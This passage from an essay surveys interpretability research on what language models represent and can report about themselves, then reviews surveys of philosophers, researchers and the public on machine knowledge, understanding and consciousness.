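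The Othello model therefore has a representation of the board that guides its moves, but it may have learned much less about the rules. In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen argued that the model updates this representation using many narrow rules, each for particular squares. Someone who understood the general rule for trapping discs could apply it to a larger board, but rules for particular squares would not carry over.

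### Right answers that a model does not give

A model's answers can also understate the information it has about lasting facts. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues defined a model's knowledge of a question by how it ranks possible answers. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The scores can be external or internal. An external score is based on the model's visible output, such as how likely it is to write an answer, or to say that the answer is correct when asked. An internal score comes from a probe that the researchers train on activations from other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the internal scores give a higher *K* than the external ones, the researchers say that the model has hidden knowledge.

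Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the scores are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Right? | Chance of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | no | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Perth | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's chance of writing them, the right answer ranks higher in only two pairs, "Canberra" against "Melbourne" and "Canberra" against "Perth", so *K* is 2/6, or about 0.33. When they are ranked by the probe's scores, the right answer ranks higher in every pair except "The city of Canberra" against "Sydney", so *K* is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model would most often answer "Sydney", although the probe of its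 activations scores "Canberra" highest.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three freely available models on about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, the internal scores gave a *K* about 40 percent higher than the external ones. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The activations clearly contain information about the right answers. It is less clear that the model has access to it, since the researchers had to train a separate program, called a probe, to extract it. The model resembles Ryle's man who has the distance to Henley stored where he cannot get at it. To show that the information guides the model's behavior, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the behavior changed.

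### Grading understanding by mechanism

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask when findings like these amount to understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of it by what a model's internal mechanisms connect.

In conceptual understanding, a single internal state represents the same thing under many descriptions. The main example is a state that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or called it "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model received a picture of it. It was strongly active only for that bridge. When the researchers held the state at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form,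 it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The answer is false, but a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives a model's internal states functions, because it keeps the states that have useful effects. If a state's function is to represent the bridge, it is in error when it responds to something else.

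The next grade, state-of-the-world understanding, connects these states into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. The highest is principled understanding, in which a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorized facts. This can happen late in training, when a network that has long done well only on its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones.

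Nanda and others worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 make 37. There are 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained it on 30 percent of them. The network turned each number *a* into an angle *θ*ₐ, as if 113 hours were marked around a clock, and combined the angles using

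cos(*θ*ₐ + *θ*ᵦ) = cos *θ*ₐ cos *θ*ᵦ − sin *θ*ₐ sin *θ*ᵦ.

Passing 113 brings the total back to the top of the clock, so the same few operations give the right remainder for every pair.

Both higher grades are open to objection. Connecting Jordan with basketball looks like ordinary knowledge of a fact. The driver who took the mechanic's word about her flat battery also knew a fact, but she understood very little. The remainder network has a general method, but a pocket calculator also adds with a compact, general circuit, and few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers designed the calculator's circuit, while the network learned its method through training. Understanding would then depend on a mechanism's history as well as on how it works.

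They also caution that sophisticated mechanisms exist in the same model alongside memorized passages and shallow statistical rules. A model might apply a principle to one problem and a crude association to the next, so they recommend asking which mechanism is handling a particular task instead of whether language models in general understand.

### A method that its owner misdescribes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

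When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Keller and Eisenmann discuss the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it and the material that carries out the procedure. In these terms, the model was right about the problem but wrong about its own procedure.

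Some ball-catchers also described their own procedure wrongly, but following their description would have made them miss. The model described carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add, so a test of whether it can explain addition would not reveal that it uses a different method. It presumably learned the schoolbook explanation from people's writing and learned its own method separately, through practice at predicting sums. Or it may simply have given the usual answer to a question about how to add two numbers, rather than a report on itself.

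### Reports about planted contents

To test whether a model can report its own states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey addressed this by inserting known concepts himself. He recorded a model's activations when it read about a word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for that word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

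Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In successful trials, it often reported detecting something before writing any word connected with the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading its own answer.

We would expect a low success rate and no false alarms from a cautious observer, like the one who missed a dot 84 percent of the time, so the model may have been more sensitive to the injections than its reports suggest. Its successes still show that a planted state can sometimes produce an accurate report, which the addition case does not show.

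Lindsey also made a model's answer begin with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If he had planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, and changing them could make that judgment wrong.

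### A workspace for words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with some contents of their minds, such as a mental image or a plan, but have no such access to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of the brain's many specialized processes can read.

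Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in several Claude models. They began by finding the internal states that tend to lead a model to say a given word, either next or later on. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations *h* would affect the activations *h*′ in the final layer, and averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

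*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*.

If *U* is the part of the model that turns the final activations into a score for each word, then *UJh* gives a rough score for how strongly the present state disposes the model to produce each word. The averaging picks out contents the model could put into words in many contexts, even if it is not about to do so.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the method showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby made the model answer "rugby". The researchers then split fuller representations of various concepts into the part their method could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the activations. Replacing it with the readable part for another item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in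 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest instead.

Other experiments tested something closer to holding a thing in mind. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" appeared in the readings although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. A topic appeared less often when they told the model to ignore it than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

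The model also uses these contents in reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

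Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A concept can be readable inside a model without affecting a particular task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readings in all these tasks, so the researchers could not tell from the readings alone which tasks depended on it.

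The model can also use information without making it reportable. It can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of each line's length, but no number appears in the readings as it does this. When someone asks for the length of a line, numbers appear and the model can report one. Gurnee and colleagues compare the unreported use of line length with blindsight. The comparison is only partial, because asking the model about the length makes it available to the model, while a blindsight patient cannot see a light just because someone asks about it.

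When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest readable patterns at each position, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer many multiple-choice questions. But under the most extensive suppression, its accuracy on questions with an unstated step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, and most of their experiments are on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also published responses it had invited from outside researchers, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that the core findings also hold for Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model. Nanda finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing but is less sure of the finer claims about its structure. In some of the Qwen examples, swapping the answer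 worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step.

### Access and experience

In 1995, Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A content is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. Gurnee's experiments measure whether a content is available in Block's first sense, and the researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything.

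Inferring experience from access requires a theory that connects them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop one, global workspace theory. In their commentary, they hold that being conscious of information is simply having it enter the workspace, so a machine could in principle meet the same standard. They think Claude already shows many of the relevant features, but stress that it has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations.

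Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more doubtful. They point out that global workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious processing in people. These comparisons can overlook conditions that both share, such as living cells or signals from a body, which a language model may lack. They think the results should make people modestly more inclined to believe that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

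They also question how closely the readable contents resemble a workspace. The experiments show that the model can report certain contents and reason with them, but these contents might influence it through many unrelated mechanisms instead of forming a single stream. The method produces only a list of single words, so the readings "dog", "man" and "bite" would not show whether the model represents a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Even setting experience aside, subjective comprehension includes seeing how things relate to each other, which a list of words leaves out.

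A model's own descriptions of experience do not settle the matter either. Gurnee and colleagues asked several models to narrate their stream of consciousness, then suppressed the strongest readable patterns in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a more detached and mechanical way. Their descriptions of an imaginary person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way, so the change does not show that the researchers had removed an experience the models were reporting.

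## Surveys of philosophers, researchers and the public

People disagree about whether to believe a language model that describes its own experience. Surveys can show how opinion divides on such questions and how people use words like "know" and "understand", but not whether a machine has experience or understanding, because most people might be wrong about that. Freire and colleagues mention a classic film of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw chases, fear and escapes.

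### Philosophers on the Chinese Room

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions asked in October 2020. One question was "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 67 percent of the 1,031 philosophers who answered it accepted or leaned toward "doesn't understand", 18 percent favored "understands", and 15 percent gave another answer.

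The question could be about Searle or the whole room. A defender of the systems reply would agree that Searle understands no Chinese but might still answer "understands". The question also leaves "understands" undefined, so a philosopher who thinks the room has the mechanic's kind of understanding but no subjective comprehension would have had trouble choosing.

Many of those who agreed with Searle's verdict may not share his reasons. In the same survey, functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, favored by 33 percent. It holds that consciousness depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. If similar people answered both questions, nearly half of the functionalists must have declined to say that the room understands. They could consistently do this if they thought that following a rule book is the wrong kind of process.

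The survey, taken two years before ChatGPT appeared, also asked philosophers whether some AI systems are conscious. About 82 percent rejected or leaned against this for the systems of 2020, and 3 percent accepted it. For future systems, 39 percent accepted it and 27 percent rejected it.

### Researchers on language models

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers who work on computer processing of human language. The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense."

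The statement is only about a possible model, so a person could agree with it while thinking that no model in 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought their field should. Agreement rose to 67 percent when the statement described a model that could also learn from images and other sources.

The even split also depends on who responded. Among researchers in the United States, 61 percent agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. They made up 58 percent of the respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. Reweighting the responses to match the association's US share would reduce agreement to roughly 45 percent. Men were also more likely than women to agree, at 58 percent compared with 37 percent.

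Only 36 percent agreed that tests using text alone could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers therefore seem to think that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that written tests would not prove it did. Someone who accepts Block's argument about the machine that looks up its answers might well hold this view.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked about knowledge instead of understanding, and about existing models as well as possible ones. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and other academic contacts. Of the 105 people who responded, about 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. Their answers were:

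| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The remaining people were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer. The samples are small. Among the computer scientists, 34 percent is 13 people and 31 percent is 12, so the group who thought current models have knowledge and the group who thought they don't differ by one person. The difference between the two professions is larger and probably real, at least among the kind of people who answer such surveys.

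Only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists denied that "non-human entities" can know things, though many respondents may have been thinking of animals.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about language models partly because they define knowledge differently. They described a case in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and asked people to rate five definitions of what it means to know this on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting 4 and 5 as agreement, 52 percent of the computer scientists accepted that knowledge is just true belief, while 49 percent of the philosophers rejected this. In both groups, more people (about 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists) agreed that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which roughly means that a person reaches the truth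 because she aims at it.

The explanation is plausible, because a looser definition would make it easier to say that a language model knows something. But the totals for each group don't establish it, because they don't show whether the people who accepted looser definitions were also the ones who credited models with knowledge.

In an example from the same paper, the language model Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. One definition requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the believer accepts, and by that standard the model does not know it. Another requires only that the belief usually lead to correct predictions, and Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model meets this standard. The stricter definition would count against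 many people too, since someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs may have forgotten the exceptions.

Wording also affected the ratings of the definitions. Sixty percent of the philosophers rejected the definition based on correct predictions, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their version put some people off. In the PhilPapers survey, 31 percent of philosophers favored "no analysis" of knowledge, which is close to the view of Timothy Williamson and others that nobody can define knowledge in terms of anything simpler. But when Fierro and colleagues tried to express Williamson's view as a definition, 84 percent of the philosophers they surveyed rejected it. These philosophers may have been objecting to something like the formal version, which says that a model knows a fact if the fact is in its "knowledge bank".

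In the PhilPapers survey, 24 percent of philosophers favored defining knowledge as justified true belief, while 47 percent of those in the smaller survey agreed with that definition. The PhilPapers question offered it as one of three options, whereas people in the smaller survey rated each definition separately and could agree with several.

### What the public ascribes to chatbots

Members of the public seem more willing than philosophers to consider that a machine might be conscious. In a survey published in 2024 and described by the University of Waterloo, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness, and about other states such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to ascribe consciousness to it. Using it may have changed their minds,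 or people who already saw it that way may have enjoyed using it more.

The news site Futurism reported that two-thirds of those surveyed seemed to believe that ChatGPT is conscious. That is a stronger claim than the university's, because a person can think that ChatGPT could be conscious, meaning she can't rule it out, without believing that it is.

People also distinguish thinking from experience. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and of other things. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. Many people seem to credit ChatGPT with something like the mechanic's abilities while doubting that it feels much. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a low rating for experience is not a rating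 of zero.

Stone also showed people news stories that described language models either in human terms or with comparisons to computing, and the difference had no effect on their ratings. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which covered 40 mental capacities, found that presenting the models as companions changed which capacities people attributed to them. People's beliefs about a chatbot's purpose may affect these judgments more than the metaphors used to describe it.

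It is also hard to know what people mean when they say that a chatbot has mental states. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that the same words can express a real belief or only a willingness to say them. Someone who says a chatbot understands her may mean only that its answers suit her. Researchers cannot tell which she means if their survey records her statement but not how she would act on it.

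*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports an experiment on whether people use "know" more loosely for machines. Participants read about environmental damage done by an agent called Jarvis and rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the damage, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. The kind of agent made no significant difference to which wording they preferred. If people used "know" more loosely for machines, participants should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis was a machine.

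This suggests that people who say a machine knows something often use "knows" in its ordinary sense. They could still be wrong about the machine, and the experiment did not test "understands", which people may use more cautiously.

### Know-how, ability and luck in ordinary speech

Philosophers often support their definitions by claiming that everyone would describe a case in a certain way, and surveys can check such claims. In 2009, John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright told 190 people about Pat, who has taught difficult ski stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them himself. Some of his students have won medals. About 81 percent judged that Pat knows how to perform the stunts but is unable to do so.

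This counts against the claim that people think know-how requires ability. Pat's story doesn't show whether they would also say that someone can be able to do something without knowing how, as most philosophers who discuss Hawley's Susie say of her.

However, the wording of Pat's story may have encouraged this answer. Readers are told that he has taught many people "how to do" the stunts, so it would be odd for them to deny that he knows how to do them. "Knows how to" can also mean knowing how a thing is done, as when Glick's man knows how to get in shape because he has been told to jog. People might answer differently if asked whether Pat has the skill or merely knows what it involves.

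Luck is supposed to undermine knowledge of facts. If know-how and understanding why something is so are both kinds of factual knowledge, luck should affect them in the same way. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) tested this in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck* by comparing people's judgments about stories that involved luck with their judgments about similar stories that didn't.

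People who reported no training in philosophy did not treat luck as a threat to knowledge of facts, know-how or understanding. They were even more willing to say that someone had know-how in the stories with luck than in those without it. People who reported some training were more inclined to say that luck destroys knowledge of facts, but less inclined to say that it destroys know-how or understanding. However, those who reported a lot of training in the theory of knowledge were more inclined to say that luck destroys understanding.

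The trained group mostly agreed with Carter and Pritchard's earlier view that know-how and understanding can be compatible with kinds of luck that rule out knowledge of facts. Training may make people better at judging such cases, or it may teach them the usual philosophical answers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Carter and colleagues describe the results as both good and bad news for their view.

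In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) tested stories in which luck seemed to undermine both a person's know-how and the claim that she acted intentionally, and participants agreed that it did. This supports the intellectualists, who think that a person who happens to cut the right wire lacks knowledge she would need to defuse the bomb on purpose. The conflict with the earlier results suggests that people's judgments depend on the details of a story as well as on whether it involves luck.

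*Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, is the clearest test of whether people ascribe understanding to someone who is right by luck. Kvanvig had argued that a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history book has understanding but not knowledge, and Grimm had replied that luck undermines both equally. The experiments used several kinds of luck, including a case in which lightning happens to assemble a creature with many true beliefs. Luck had only a weak effect on whether people ascribed knowledge or understanding, and they were no more willing to ascribe understanding than knowledge. The results support Kvanvig's view that people tend to ascribe understanding despite luck, as well as Grimm's view that luck affects understanding no differently from knowledge.

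People distinguish knowing from understanding in other cases. In 2016, Wilkenfeld and colleagues reported that people are more reluctant to say that someone understands than that she knows when she has very little explanatory information. An example is a driver who knows only that her battery is flat. This reluctance went along with an unwillingness to defer to the person as an expert, so people may use "understands" partly to identify those they would ask for help.

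Philosophers who appeal to what "we" would say should take such findings into account, but the findings only describe how people use the words and don't show which usage is better. Wilkenfeld and colleagues argue that people could sensibly let luck count against knowledge, understanding, both or neither, depending on what they use the words for. Suppose a stranger tells you the right time from a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. How she got the answer hardly matters if you only want to catch the next train, but it matters a lot if you plan to ask her again in an hour.
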